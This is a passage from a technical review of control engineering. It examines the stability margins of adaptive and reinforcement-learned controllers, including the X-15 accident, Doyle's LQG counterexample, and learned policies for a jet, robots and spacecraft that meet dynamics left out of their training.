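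Boundedness guarantees little about the quality of control. With k_y fixed at −16.7, the loop has a damping ratio of only about 0.4 per cent. Under a constant reference of 10, the gain repeatedly moved to the limit and away again in a limit cycle. The designer must also know something about the omitted lag to choose a safe limit, because the proof requires the real plant to be stable at that limit. A tighter limit would leave more margin, but might exclude gains needed to control the plant.

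### A recent theorem for neural-network models

Li (2026), in *Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems*, proves a result for controllers that keep fitting a nonlinear model, which may be a neural network. At each time step, the controller fits the model to all past data and then chooses the command that should produce the requested output. The real plant may differ from the best model by an error η, provided that at every step

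|η| ≤ δ(1 + ‖Y‖ + ‖U‖),

where Y and U hold a fixed number of recent outputs and commands. If δ is below a certain threshold, the average squared output and command stay bounded.

The theorem holds without a specially varied reference, but its other assumptions are strict. The parameters must lie in a known bounded set, and the fit must be close to the best possible one at every step. The controller must be able to solve the model for a command of reasonable size, and the commands must not grow while the outputs stay small. A strongly resonant mode missing from the model may also violate the limit on η, because it can keep ringing after the commands that excited it have left the recent record.

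The bound on the tracking error contains a term proportional to δ^(4/(d+2)), where δ measures the model error and d is the number of parameters. For a network with 1,000 parameters, making the model error a thousand times smaller reduces this term by less than 3 per cent. Li adds that a larger network may fit the plant better but tolerate less error, and leaves that trade-off to future work. The theorem shows that some model error is tolerable in principle, but gives no practical margin for a large network.

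### Adaptive controllers in flight

The best-known accident with an adaptive controller predates this theory. One of the three X-15 rocket planes carried Honeywell's MH-96, which kept its gains as high as it could without letting a small oscillation in the loop grow too large. The controller was reliable over a test programme of 65 flights. On 15 November 1967 the aircraft went out of control at 230,000 feet (70 km) and nearly Mach 5, according to *The X-15 3-65 Accident*. The pilot, Major Michael Adams, died.

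NASA (2015) reports that a limit cycle in the control system prevented the aircraft from recovering in pitch. Analysts studied the limit cycle with describing functions, which replace a nonlinear part of the loop with a gain that depends on the size of the oscillation. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* concludes only that the interplay between the controller and the aircraft might have led to the instability. The MH-96 controller did not use the update rule in Rohrs's example, so the accident is not a confirmed case of the same mechanism.

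NASA later flew an adaptive neural network with a simulated destabilising fault. Adaptation improved the stability margins, but the network's parameters kept changing as long as the aircraft manoeuvred. NASA has also used an F/A-18 fighter to test an adaptive controller for launch vehicles. This controller adjusts only the overall gain of an ordinary autopilot, so under reasonable assumptions engineers can still use the usual gain and phase margins.

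In the Learn-to-Fly project, a small uncrewed aircraft starts with a rough model of its aerodynamics and improves it during flight. *L1 Adaptive Control with Switched Reference Models* (Snyder, Zhao and Hovakimyan, 2021) describes flights in which the computer updated the model five times a second and adjusted the controller to match. A faster adaptive layer corrected for the remaining difference between the model and the measured motion. A filter separates the estimates from the commands to stop fast adaptation from destabilising the loop.

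The aircraft also had unmodelled dynamics. A separate loop changed the throttle to hold the speed, but the flight controller received no information about it, so part of the thrust appeared in the learned model as lift. The aircraft still followed its commands well and recovered when the team switched on the autopilot near a stall. One flight with the adaptive layer and one without it both went well, but they used different learned models, so comparing them doesn't show how much the layer helped.

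On some flights, the team deliberately made the aircraft unstable in pitch or roll. The controller derived its target dynamics from the learned model, and these settled within a few seconds. Snyder and colleagues could verify that those dynamics were stable only if updates were at least 2.15 seconds apart, but the aircraft updated them every 0.2 seconds. They suggest the calculation may be too strict, partly because the updates soon stopped making a difference.

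The team added small oscillating test signals to the control surfaces, much as Åström had recommended. They also found that learning and control can conflict. In simulation, a controller that suppressed disturbances too well made the aerodynamics harder to learn.

### Frozen policies and policies that keep learning

Freezing the gains in the constant-disturbance run at any time before k_y reached −17 would have kept the loop stable. A policy with fixed parameters can't fail through this kind of drift, although one with internal memory is a partial exception because its memory can change how strongly it responds. Drift is a risk for policies that continue to learn in operation, including a frozen policy with an adaptive layer on top. A short successful test is weak evidence that such policies are stable, since Rohrs's loop can appear stable for 13 minutes and then fail.

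Missing lag can also destabilise a frozen policy. Suppose a training algorithm searches for k_y in a simulator containing only 2/(s + 1), with a reward that favours a small error under a constant disturbance. In that simulator, k_y = −20 is stable and leaves an error about 14 times smaller than k_y = −1, so it gets a higher reward. If the policy is then frozen at k_y = −20 and run on the real plant, the closed loop is unstable from the start.

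## Does a controller trained by reward keep any stability margin?

The stability calculations used for hand-designed controllers also apply to controllers trained by reward. Once training ends, the policy is a fixed function, and near a steady state almost any smooth function is close to linear.

### A smooth policy acts as a set of gains

Suppose a policy u = π(y, y′) gives no command when the plant is at rest at y = 0. For small deviations,

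u ≈ k₁y + k₂y′,

where k₁ and k₂ are the slopes of π at the resting point. With several measurements and commands, the slopes form a matrix called the *Jacobian*. The software that trains neural networks already computes such slopes, so an engineer can read off the gains of a very large network. For a small network u = W₂ tanh(W₁x), with x the list of measurements, the Jacobian at rest is simply the matrix product W₂W₁.

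By the Hartman–Grobman theorem, a smooth nonlinear loop behaves like its linear approximation close to rest, unless one of the linear modes is exactly on the edge of stability. *Stochastic Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees for Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems* (2024) uses this theorem to prove that a neural policy is stable near rest if its Jacobian is close enough to the optimal gains. Stability near rest depends on the plant and the policy's Jacobian, regardless of whether an engineer calculated that Jacobian or a training algorithm found it.

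### A reward that selects the failing controller

The rigid model of the two masses on a spring was 2y″ = u. Suppose a simulator contains only this model, and the reward at each moment is −(4y² + u²), which penalises distance from the target and effort. Write v for y′ and define

V = 5.66y² + 8yv + 5.66v².

Differentiating V and substituting the plant's equation gives

4y² + u² = (u + 2y + 2.83v)² − V′.

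Now add up both sides over a long trial that ends at rest. The total penalty is the starting value of V plus the sum of (u + 2y + 2.83v)² over time. No policy can change the first part, and the second part is zero only if

u = −2y − 2.83y′

throughout. This is therefore the best possible policy for that reward, and a neural network of any size can at most match it.

It is the same control law that failed the Routh test in the two-mass example with the sensor on B and passed it with the sensor on A. The simulator has no spring, so it gives the same reward in both cases.

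A different reward would have produced a safe policy. If the weight on y² is q instead of 4, the optimal policy is u = −√q y − 2q^(1/4) y′. Changing q changes the speed of the rigid response but not its damping ratio, which stays at 0.71. With the sensor on B, the real loop is stable once q is below about 0.0016, which is 2,500 times smaller than 4. This limit can't be found in the rigid simulator, because the loop there is stable for every positive q.

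### Where the linear argument stops

Some policies have no single slope at rest. If the reward doesn't penalise effort, the best policy may always apply maximum effort in one direction or the other. Its gain at the switching point is effectively infinite, so even a short unmodelled lag makes it chatter back and forth.

Many networks use *ReLU* units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. Their slope can change abruptly at rest. *Training Dynamics and Induced Preconditioning of ReLU Policy Gradient for Scalar LQR* (2026) analyses such a policy on a plant with one state,

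x_{t+1} = a x_t + b u_t,

where the policy has one gain K₁ on one side of zero and another, K₂, on the other. The study defines the stability margin as the smaller of 1 − |a + bK₁| and 1 − |a + bK₂|. Training kept this margin above zero, and quickly increased it when it started out small.

Reward can push a policy away from instability, because disturbances near the stability boundary die away slowly and keep adding to the penalty. But this only applies to modes that are in the simulator and affect the reward. With more than one state, switching between two gains can also be unstable, even if each is stable by itself.

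Saturation also limits the argument. The policy u = −tanh(2y + 2.83y′) has the failing gains near rest but never commands a force above 1. With the sensor on B, a small vibration still grows, but it levels off at about 0.3 units to each side, where the damper removes energy as fast as the force-limited motor supplies it. The masses therefore keep shaking indefinitely instead of flying apart.

Near rest, a policy with memory acts as a linear filter, so it could in principle learn a notch, or a phase shift that damps the vibration. But a notch would earn no extra reward in a simulator without the spring.

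Letting the policy observe the extra motion doesn't necessarily help either. Suppose it receives the positions of both masses, but training uses the rigid simulator, where the two positions are always equal. Any policy that applies the optimal law to the weighted average

z = αx_A + (1 − α)x_B

gets the maximum reward. On the real plant, the loop is stable if α is above about 0.43 and unstable if it is below. Training has no reason to prefer one value over another, so the outcome may depend on the random numbers the network started with.

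### Good margins when the policy sees the whole state

The optimal policy for the rigid plant is an example of the linear quadratic regulator (LQR) that Pei and Rothhaar used on their pole-cart rig. Its loop response is L(s) = (2 + 2.83s)/(2s²), and a short calculation gives

|1 + L(iω)|² = 1 + 1/ω⁴.

The left side is the squared distance between the Nyquist curve and the point −1, so the curve stays more than 1 away from that point and can't cross the real axis between −2 and 0. The loop therefore stays stable if the designer halves the gain or increases it by any factor, and the phase margin is at least 60°.

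Every continuous-time LQR design that measures the whole state has these margins. In a 2000 email titled *Re: question about robustness of LQR controllers*, the control theorist Ian Postlethwaite adds that they apply to each command channel taken separately. With sampled measurements, the margins approach these values as the sampling rate rises.

A learned policy can inherit the stability margins of an LQR controller. *Stabilizing Dynamical Systems via Policy Gradient Methods* (2021) builds on a proof that gradient training on a linear plant with a quadratic reward converges to the LQR gains. With small enough steps, each update reduces the gap to the optimal reward by at least a fixed proportion.

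However, the LQR margins cover only limited errors in gain or phase. With the sensor on B, the spring multiplies the rigid model's response at 10 radians per second by 50 and adds 89° of lag. An error that large is outside the guarantee, even though the margins look generous.

*Model-Based Data-Efficient and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests learned state feedback on a plant with a lag that the design ignores. Even when the lag's time constant is quite small, the designer has to accept a significantly slower response to keep the loop stable. The study concludes that, for robustness, methods that learn a model first are preferable to model-free ones.

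### No guaranteed margin when it doesn't

*LQG control* is the optimal method for a linear plant with Gaussian noise and incomplete measurements. It estimates the state from the measurements and applies the LQR gains to the estimate. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that this method has no guaranteed stability margins.

The counterexample has two states,

x₁′ = x₁ + x₂ + w, x₂′ = x₂ + u + w,

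and the controller measures only x₁, with noise of strength 1. The disturbance w has strength σ, and the penalty is q(x₁ + x₂)² + u². The optimal command is −f times the sum of the two estimated states, with f = 2 + √(4 + q). To correct the estimates, the controller adds d times the measurement error to both of them, with d = 2 + √(4 + σ).

Now suppose the real actuator is m times as strong as the model assumes. The constant term of the closed loop's characteristic polynomial is 1 + (1 − m)df. It has to be positive for stability, which requires

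m < 1 + 1/(df).

For q = σ = 1,000, both f and d are about 33.7 and the limit is 1.0009, so an actuator 0.1 per cent stronger than expected makes the loop unstable. If the controller measured x₂ directly, the same gain f would keep the loop stable for every m above 0.06.

The penalty helps explain why the margin is so small. It is zero whenever x₁ and x₂ cancel, and the closed loop has slow modes in which they nearly cancel. These modes take about 30 seconds to decay substantially, but speeding them up would hardly improve the score. A slight error in the actuator's strength is enough to make one of them grow. Larger values of q and σ reduce the margin further, and no positive margin is guaranteed for all LQG designs.

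Like the LQG controller, a policy that can't observe a hidden pendulum or spring lacks the LQR guarantee, because its measurements don't determine the plant's state. The policy is worse off if the hidden mode was also missing from training. LQG is at least stable when its model is exact, but the policy trained on the rigid plant fails on the real one even if the masses and the actuator's strength are exactly right.

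More accurate learning doesn't solve this problem, because a learner that converges to a fragile optimum becomes fragile too. *A Globally Convergent Policy Gradient Method for Linear Quadratic Gaussian (LQG) Control* (2023) gives a condition under which training approaches the LQG optimum, and compares the frequency responses of the learned and optimal controllers after 100,000 updates.

### The Venkataraman and Seiler study

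Venkataraman and Seiler tested this by treating Doyle's problem as reinforcement learning. They sampled the plant every 0.1 seconds, used q = σ = 1,000 and set the reward to minus the LQG penalty. The policy had two memory states and four adjustable numbers, and its form contained no information about the plant. The algorithm started from 30,000 random settings, took 100 gradient steps from each and kept the best result.

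The second plant was a simplified flexible aircraft, with a rigid mode at 1 radian per second and a lightly damped bending mode at 10. Here the policy had three memory states and six adjustable parameters. The LQG controller needs four memory states, so the policy could not copy it exactly. The search was run 25 times.

| Plant | Controller | Cost (lower is better) | Disk margin (1 = no tolerance) |
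|---|---|---|---|
| Doyle's | LQG | 137,300 | 1.0007 |
| Doyle's | Learned | 148,800 | 1.009 |
| Flexible aircraft | LQG | 0.0072 | 1.0091 |
| Flexible aircraft | Learned, 25 trials | 0.0075 to 0.0085 | 1.0131 to 1.31 |

On Doyle's plant, the learned policy came within about 8 per cent of the best possible cost. Raising the loop gain by 1.1 per cent, or adding a third of a degree of lag, would make the loop unstable. The policy's margin is slightly better than LQG's, but probably only because the search stopped short of the optimum. In an earlier draft, Venkataraman and Seiler (2018) used random search instead of gradient steps and came to the same conclusion.

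In the 25 aircraft trials, the reward was a poor guide to the stability margin. The policies' costs differed by at most 13 per cent, but some policies could barely tolerate a 1 per cent change in gain while others could tolerate 31 per cent. Even a disk margin of 1.31 guarantees only about 2.3 dB of gain margin and 15° of phase margin, well short of the 6 dB and 30° customary for rockets.

Margins this small matter even when a policy is trained on a physical machine instead of in a simulator. Venkataraman and Seiler point out that the policy could become unstable as the machine ages, or when a manufacturer copies it to other machines of the same type.

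The study used linear policies and computed gradients and rewards exactly from matrix equations, whereas ordinary training estimates them from noisy trials. The exact gradients rule out sampling error as the cause of the small margins. A more important limit is that the aircraft's bending mode was present throughout training. The experiment shows that reward can produce a fragile controller for a known plant, but it doesn't test what happens when a mode is missing from training.

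### Noise and random gain during training

On Doyle's plant, adding more disturbances during training makes a policy less robust. Venkataraman and Seiler report that the stability margins shrink as the disturbance grows. In the formula above, likewise, a larger σ increases d and brings the limit on m closer to 1. Stronger noise makes the controller correct its estimates more aggressively, but doesn't expose it to a plant that responds differently to commands.

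The effect of noise on the margins also depends on where it enters. Doyle's disturbance pushes both states equally. For the same plant, *doyle counterexample* compares several designs, including one in which the noise enters through the command channel. With q = 1, raising the assumed strength of that noise from 1 to 10¹² increases the largest tolerable gain factor from 1.08 to 167, and the controller recovers the full LQR margins. Engineers call this *loop transfer recovery*. So random forces at the motor may improve a policy's margins where random forces elsewhere reduce them.

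Venkataraman and Seiler's own remedy is to vary the plant's response during training instead. They multiply the command in each trial by 1 + δ, where δ is a random number between −b and b, and maximise the average reward over the trials. As they raised b from 0 to 0.4, the disk margin increased on both plants, but performance worsened.

The method works because an unstable trial incurs a very large penalty. With b = 0.1, a policy that becomes unstable when the gain rises by 1 per cent would fail in nearly half the trials, so the search would reject it. The trainer needs no equations for the plant and can apply the random factor in a simulator or on hardware.

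Randomising the gain would not be enough to make the two-mass policy safe with the sensor on B, though. In the rigid simulator, the policy is already stable for every gain factor from 0.6 to 1.4, so none of these trials becomes unstable. Both of the policy's gains would have to fall sevenfold, and nothing in the randomised trials would drive that reduction.

Designers can also change the reward. Lowering the penalty on deviations improves the margin on Doyle's plant, but Venkataraman and Seiler warn that the effect can be hard to predict on more complex plants. *Improving cosmological reach of a gravitational wave observatory using Deep Loop Shaping* (2025) bases the reward on the frequency content of the loop's signals, much as engineers specify it by hand. It reports that the resulting neural controllers improved performance without compromising robustness. A third option is to impose a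 margin as a constraint. In a simulation in *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers* (Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler, 2024), this reduced the reward by about a quarter.

### Measuring margins from trials

An engineer can measure a loop's gain and phase margins without its equations by gradually amplifying or delaying the commands until the loop becomes unstable. If the loop begins to oscillate at f cycles per second when the added delay reaches Δt seconds, the phase margin is approximately 360fΔt degrees.

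Shin, He and Tsourdos (2019), in *A Domain-Knowledge-Aided Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Flight Control Design*, measured the stability margins of a learned autopilot for a simulated fast, tail-steered aircraft that is unstable without control. At three altitudes, the gain margin was above 6 dB and the phase margin was above 45°, so training by reward doesn't always produce a fragile controller.

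Their policy relied partly on conventional design, since the network only chose the four gains of a standard autopilot, based on the aircraft's speed, height and angle to the airflow. The reward compared the aircraft's motion with a realistic target response and penalised rapid fin movements. Training was ineffective when the network had to command the fins directly. The simulation also contained no bending modes.

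Turchetta, Krause and Trimpe (2019) made the measured margin part of the training objective in *Robust Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Multi-objective Bayesian Optimization*. They balanced a *Furuta pendulum*, which is like the pole on a cart except that a rotating arm moves the pivot. The controller had four gains. They found the largest delay it could tolerate by binary search, repeatedly halving the range of possible delays. They used the same method to measure the *lower gain margin*, which is how far the commands can shrink before the pendulum falls.

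They trained five controllers with each method in a rigid-body simulation, then ran each one five times on the real pendulum. A run counted as a failure if the pendulum tilted more than 20°.

| Test on the real pendulum | Trained for reward only | Reward and delay margin | Reward and lower gain margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 80% failed | 32% failed | 0% failed |
| Noise added to the motor voltage | 80% | 20% | 0% |
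| Noise added to the angle readings | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| 2 grams added to the pendulum | 100% | 84% | 0% |

The reward-only controllers that failed lasted about a second. The percentages are imprecise because each method had only five controllers, but the difference is large. When Turchetta and colleagues trained one controller of each kind directly on the hardware, both tolerated an extra 5 grams. With 9 grams, the reward-only controller failed in all five runs and the other in none.

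These failures may have the opposite cause to those in the two-mass example. The reward penalised motor voltage heavily, which favours weak gains, and an upright pendulum falls if the gain is too low. Rewarding the controller for tolerating weaker commands would correct that fault. The experiment supports measuring margins before transfer, but it is weak evidence about hidden modes.

Short trials can also miss instability. Training runs lasted 5 seconds, and some controllers that appeared to tolerate a delay were unstable in longer simulations. Turchetta and colleagues add that gain and delay margins may not fully describe a loop's robustness.

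### Margins of neural policies

The most direct measurements on neural networks come from simulated quadcopters. These networks learned by reproducing optimal flight paths rather than by trial and error, but the linear argument applies to them equally. *On the stability analysis of deep neural network representations* (2018) linearises several of them at hover and calculates the delay at which each becomes unstable. Networks with one hidden layer tolerated considerably longer delays than deeper ones, even though deeper networks generally come closer to the optimal control law.

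A stability margin calculated at hover may not hold in fast flight. *Aggressive Online Control of a Quadrotor via Deep Network Representations* (2019) reports a delay margin of 63.8 milliseconds for one network, based on a linear model around hover. In simulated manoeuvres with the same network, the quadcopter became less stable as the delay increased, and at 36 milliseconds it could neither follow its path nor hover at the end. The calculated margin applies only to small motions around hover, and the quadcopter was moving too fast to stay within that range.

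Training can also raise a controller's gains without anyone noticing. *Action-Increment-Constrained Policy Optimization for Smooth Online Adaptive Critic Flight Control* (2025) records the slopes of its flight-control networks as they learn. Variants that explored for longer ended up with higher slopes and followed their targets more accurately. Choosing by tracking error alone would therefore favour these variants, even though higher gain at an unmodelled mode can be dangerous.

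Most of the evidence on unmodelled delay comes from simulated responses. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Smith-Predictor Delay Compensation* (2026) adds delay to the commands of a policy with fixed parameters and finds that control deteriorates as the delay grows. With a 10-second delay, the policy does worse on an unstable plant than on a stable one. According to the study, these results depend on the particular controller and settings, so they don't define general delay margins. Even among methods designed to handle delay, most have no formal guarantee of closed-loop stability, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (2026).

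## What happens when a learned controller meets dynamics missing from its training?

A policy that is optimal for a rigid simulator can still fail on two masses joined by a spring, according to a calculation on this deliberately simple plant. Researchers have run similar tests on simulated aircraft and spacecraft, but they usually left something milder than a spring out of training, such as a sensor delay, a servo's speed limit, noise, or a small error in the mass distribution.

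When a learned controller is tested with dynamics missing from its training, the motion may diverge, settle into a sustained oscillation, follow its target less accurately, or hardly change. Only divergence and sustained oscillation count as a loss of stability. A drop in reward isn't enough to distinguish these outcomes, because reward also falls when a stable loop has a noisy sensor.

### A pitch controller for a small jet

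In *Reinforcement Learning for Flight Control*, Neumark (2025) tested policies on a simulation of a Cessna Citation II, a small jet that Delft University of Technology uses for research. The policies move the elevator, a control surface on the tail, to make the aircraft's pitch angle follow a target. They were trained on a linear model of the aircraft flying at 90 metres per second. The model included the elevator's lag, with a time constant of 77 milliseconds, but left out sensor noise and bias, delays of 15 milliseconds in the measured pitch rate and 90 milliseconds in the measured pitch angle, and the elevator's maximum speed of 20° per second.

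Neumark omitted the speed limit on purpose. During training, the algorithm explores by trying random commands, which can jump from one end of the elevator's 32° range to the other in a single step. A speed-limited elevator needs 1.6 seconds to cross that range, so it never reaches most of the commanded positions. Policies trained with the limit performed poorly.

Neumark trained ten policies with an ordinary network, which has no memory, and ten with a *long short-term memory* layer, which carries information from one time step to the next. Neumark then chose one policy of each kind, based on its results in the training simulator, and tested both alongside a hand-tuned linear controller. Each went through 64 simulated runs, which covered sixteen combinations of sensor and elevator effects, two target signals, and both the linear model and a detailed nonlinear one.

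The table gives results for a sudden step in the target. Each cell gives the tracking error as a percentage of the target, then the control activity, which is the average speed of the elevator command in radians per second. Neumark counted control as adequate when the error was below 10 per cent and the activity was below 0.1.

| Change from the training simulator | Policy with memory | Policy without memory | Linear controller |
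|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1%, 0.038 | 8.1%, 0.026 | 5.6%, 0.045 |
| Noise and bias added | 7.0%, 0.086 | 7.9%, 0.46 | 5.9%, 0.57 |
| Delays added | 8.8%, 0.043 | 10.3%, 0.031 | 7.5%, 0.15 |
| Speed limit added | 7.7%, 0.039 | 8.7%, 0.026 | 33.8%, 0.24 |
| All three added, nonlinear model | 8.9%, 0.098 | 11.5%, 0.39 | 55.6%, 0.29 |
| Elevator lag removed | 6.4%, 0.031 | 8.9%, 10 | 5.0%, 0.025 |

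The policy with memory stayed within both limits in all 64 runs, though only just in the hardest one. The policy without memory kept following the target but often moved the elevator far too much. Neither policy diverged. The linear controller failed to stabilise the aircraft when the speed limit was combined with the elevator's lag.

These are results for two selected policies, and the full set did less well. With every missing effect switched on in the linear model, only two of the ten policies with memory met both limits, and none of the ten without memory did. Some policies had already failed in the training simulator, even though policies of the same kind differed only in the random numbers their networks started from.

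The switch to the nonlinear model added little difficulty. Neumark points out that the Citation's dynamics are nearly linear in normal flight, and attributes the differences between runs to the sensors and the elevator. Two earlier reinforcement-learning controllers for the same aircraft gave similar results. One still tracked well with biased sensor noise and a simple elevator lag, although its commands became noisier. The other coped with a speed limit that was absent from its training.

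### An elevator faster than the one in training

The largest change in the table came from removing the elevator's lag, which made the plant easier to control. The memoryless policy's control activity rose nearly 400-fold, from 0.026 to 10 radians per second. The policy was in effect switching the elevator back and forth, changing its command by an average of 5.7° from one 10-millisecond step to the next.

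The policy had trained with an elevator that smoothed its commands, so abrupt commands did little harm. When the elevator responded instantly, the same commands produced violent movements. A policy can therefore depend on a lag in its simulator, and a real machine that responds faster than the simulated one can cause an oscillation, just as a slower one can.

With the speed limit but no lag, the memoryless policy again began to oscillate, with an activity of 0.95 radians per second. For commands smaller than about 2°, a speed-limited elevator reaches its commanded position sooner than a lagging one, because it moves at full speed from the start. With both the lag and the speed limit, the more realistic case, the policy's activity was as low as in training.

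The tracking error barely reflected any of this. It rose from 8.1 to 8.9 per cent when the lag disappeared, and fell slightly for a smoothly varying target. An oscillating elevator mainly affects the pitch rate. For a rigid body pushed at frequency ω, the amplitude of the angle is the amplitude of the angular acceleration divided by ω², so a fast oscillation hardly changes the angle.

A reward that depends only on the angle has the same weakness. Neumark found that the pitch rate could oscillate violently while the angle stayed close to its target, and added a penalty for pitch rates above 10° per second. Eight of the ten memoryless policies still moved the elevator at high frequency in the training simulator itself.

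### An extra delay that starts an oscillation

The standard delays made tracking slightly worse for both policies. To find their limits, Neumark increased the delay between command and elevator from 10 to 50 milliseconds and repeated the step. The policy with memory oscillated for about four seconds and then settled, while the policy without memory went into a sustained oscillation. In the nonlinear model, the oscillation of the policy without memory died away after about twelve seconds, so this loop was close to the edge of stability at 50 milliseconds.

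This was the clearest loss of stability by a policy in the study, yet the tracking error rose only from 10.3 to 10.8 per cent. The control activity rose from 0.031 to 0.47, but sensor noise alone had produced almost the same value, 0.46, in a loop that was not unstable. To tell instability from noise, an engineer has to look at the motion over time, or remove the noise and check whether the oscillation continues.

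Neumark attributes the advantage of the policy with memory to its record of earlier measurements and commands, from which it can infer how fast the elevator is moving. This is plausible, but the detailed comparison rests on one policy of each kind. A controller can also tolerate delay without memory. When Neumark lowered a gain in the linear controller, its response to the standard delays became similar to that of the policy with memory under the longer delay. He concludes that networks without memory are not inherently more robust to delay than a linear controller that performs equally well.

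### Why the linear controller failed

A limit on the elevator's speed delays large commands more than small ones. If a controller commands an oscillation of 1° to each side at 10 radians per second, the elevator has to reach 10° per second. Its limit is 20° per second, so the limit adds no lag. An oscillation of 5° at the same frequency would require 50° per second. The elevator instead traces a triangular wave of only 3.1° to each side and runs about 51° late in phase. Its ordinary lag would delay any command at this frequency by 38°, whatever the command's size.

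A loop can therefore be stable for gentle commands and unstable for sharp ones. In the linear model with lag and a speed limit, the linear controller followed a smooth target with an error of 4.7 per cent but could not settle after a step. In the nonlinear model, it failed on the smooth target too. The short pendulum on NASA's pole-cart rig showed a similar dependence on amplitude, for a different physical reason.

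The comparison does not show that learning was the better method. Neumark tuned the linear controller without the speed limit because including it would have required entirely different gains. The policies had not trained with the limit either, but they received the elevator's measured position as an input and the linear controller did not. A slow elevator immediately creates a gap between the commanded and measured positions. A linear controller that used the same measurement might have performed as well.

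### Motors and delays in robots

Robots can have the same problem at every joint. A simple simulator applies the commanded torque instantly, but on a real robot the command takes time to arrive and the motor takes time to build up torque.

A single joint without gravity is enough to show how much this matters. Suppose that training produces a policy that gives the simulated joint a frequency ω₀ and a damping ratio of 0.71:

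θ″ + 1.41ω₀θ′ + ω₀²θ = 0.

If the real joint adds a pure delay, the loop becomes unstable once the delay exceeds 0.74/ω₀ seconds. If it instead adds a motor lag with time constant τ, the equation becomes

τθ‴ + θ″ + 1.41ω₀θ′ + ω₀²θ = 0,

which is stable only if τ is below 1.41/ω₀.

| Response in the simulator | Longest tolerable delay | Longest tolerable motor time constant |
|---|---|---|
| 5 radians per second | 147 ms | 283 ms |
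| 20 radians per second | 37 ms | 71 ms |
| 50 radians per second | 15 ms | 28 ms |

Delay and lag use up the same tolerance. At 10 radians per second, the joint could tolerate a delay of 74 milliseconds if the motor had no lag. With a motor as slow as the Citation's elevator, it could tolerate only 24 milliseconds. Sampling also uses up tolerance, since a policy that runs 50 times a second adds about 10 to 30 milliseconds of delay.

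In a simulator without these effects, training does not penalize a response for being too fast for the real joint. With the quadratic reward used for the two masses, multiplying the weight on position error by 16 doubles the speed of the response and halves the delay the joint can tolerate.

Legged robots are especially exposed because they need to respond quickly, as a leg may have only a fraction of a second to catch the body. Because motor torque is limited, an unstable joint may only tremble, and the robot may keep its balance for some time. Neumark writes that reinforcement learning in robotics typically produces highly active, oscillating policies, whose effects include jerky motion, vibration and mechanical wear. Some of these policies are stable and merely amplify noise.

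### How abrupt commands excite fast modes

Some learned policies mostly switch between extremes. Meijkamp (2024), in *Robust Attitude Control in Active Debris Removal Missions using Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies to turn a simulated spacecraft after it has captured debris. A policy trained with the common algorithm PPO often alternated between full torque in opposite directions. Policies trained with another algorithm, TD3, on a flexible version of the spacecraft were more extreme. In the example shown, the torque was almost always at its limit and kept switching direction for the first 105 seconds. This happened even though the reward penalised torque.

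Switching can start an oscillation without a hidden mode. Take a rigid body whose policy applies an angular acceleration of 1 radian per second squared, always against the sign of θ + θ′. Give the actuator a time constant of 77 milliseconds and add a pure delay. The body then never comes to rest. Describing functions, which analysts also used on the X-15's limit cycle, predict the following:

| Added delay | Frequency | Swing in angle | Swing in turning rate |
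|---|---|---|---|
| 10 ms | 34 radians per second | 0.02° | 0.8° per second |
| 50 ms | 14 radians per second | 0.27° | 3.7° per second |

Either oscillation would barely affect a reward based on the angle. A smooth policy u = −K(θ + θ′) would settle if K stayed below about 94 with the shorter delay or 20 with the longer one. A switch exceeds any such limit because its gain is effectively infinite where θ + θ′ changes sign. A neural network with a very steep slope near rest behaves much the same way.

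Sudden switching also spreads the command over many frequencies. A torque that jumps between +1 and −1 at a steady frequency is the sum of sine waves at that frequency and its odd multiples. The wave at three times the frequency has a third of the amplitude of the main one, the wave at five times has a fifth, and so on. Slow switching can therefore excite a much faster mode.

The two masses on a spring have a flexible mode at 10 radians per second. If the force on A switches between +1 and −1 at 3.33 radians per second, its third harmonic has the same frequency as that mode. The spring's length then oscillates with an amplitude of about 0.21 units. A steady force of 1 would change the length by 0.01, so the vibration is about twenty times larger. It takes several tens of seconds to reach that size because the mode has only 1 per cent damping.

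This vibration becomes unstable only if the sensor detects it and the policy's response adds energy to it. But even a stable forced vibration can damage a structure or push sensor readings outside the range covered in the policy's training.

Noise can have a similar effect when a policy has no memory. In the Citation tests, the memoryless policy updated its commands 100 times a second, and noise raised its activity from 0.026 to 0.46 radians per second. Such rapid changes can excite structural modes with frequencies far above that of the pitching motion. The thesis evaluated the movements mainly as a source of vibration and wear.

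### Spacecraft policies trained as rigid bodies

Two studies trained spacecraft policies in ideal conditions and then changed the conditions. In *Application of deep reinforcement learning for attitude control of a satellite*, Loettgen, Ceriotti and colleagues (2022) trained a policy to turn a simulated 6 kg satellite, about the size of a large shoebox, to within 0.25° of a target in 100 seconds. The policy kept its pointing accuracy when the satellite's mass distribution differed from the one in training, but became less accurate when the sensors were noisy.

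Loettgen and colleagues mention sloshing propellant and moving solar panels as reasons the mass distribution might be wrong. But in each simulation the distribution was fixed, and nothing inside the satellite moved. The distribution typically tilted the satellite's natural axes of rotation by about 4° or less. The good result therefore shows that the controller tolerates a wrong parameter, but the simulations didn't test the missing state that real slosh would add.

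The loss of accuracy from noise isn't a sign of instability either. The simulated satellite calculated its orientation by adding up noisy readings of its turning rate, so the calculated orientation drifted from the true one. No controller that relied on this information alone could have corrected the drift.

Meijkamp tested more kinds of error and included a conventional controller, which set the torque from the angle and turning rate. Meijkamp trained policies on a perfect rigid spacecraft, then tested them with noise, constant bias or drift in the gyroscope. No policy ended any episode within the pointing requirement, and neither did the conventional controller. With a constant bias, the best policies from the four algorithms missed by averages of 8° to 19°, compared with 24° for the conventional controller. With noise, they missed by 13° to 67°, compared with 21°, so neither approach was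 consistently better.

Small errors in the torque or the mass distribution did much less harm to the rigid craft. Rotating the axes of the mass distribution mainly affected the TD3 policies, which met the requirement in 82 per cent of episodes. The conventional controller always met it.

The same rotation lowered success rates more on the flexible spacecraft, even though those policies had trained with the flexibility present. The rate fell to 79 per cent for the best algorithm in this test and to 2 per cent for TD3, while the conventional controller again succeeded every time. But the average final error stayed below 1°, so the policies still controlled the spacecraft when they missed the strict requirement for success.

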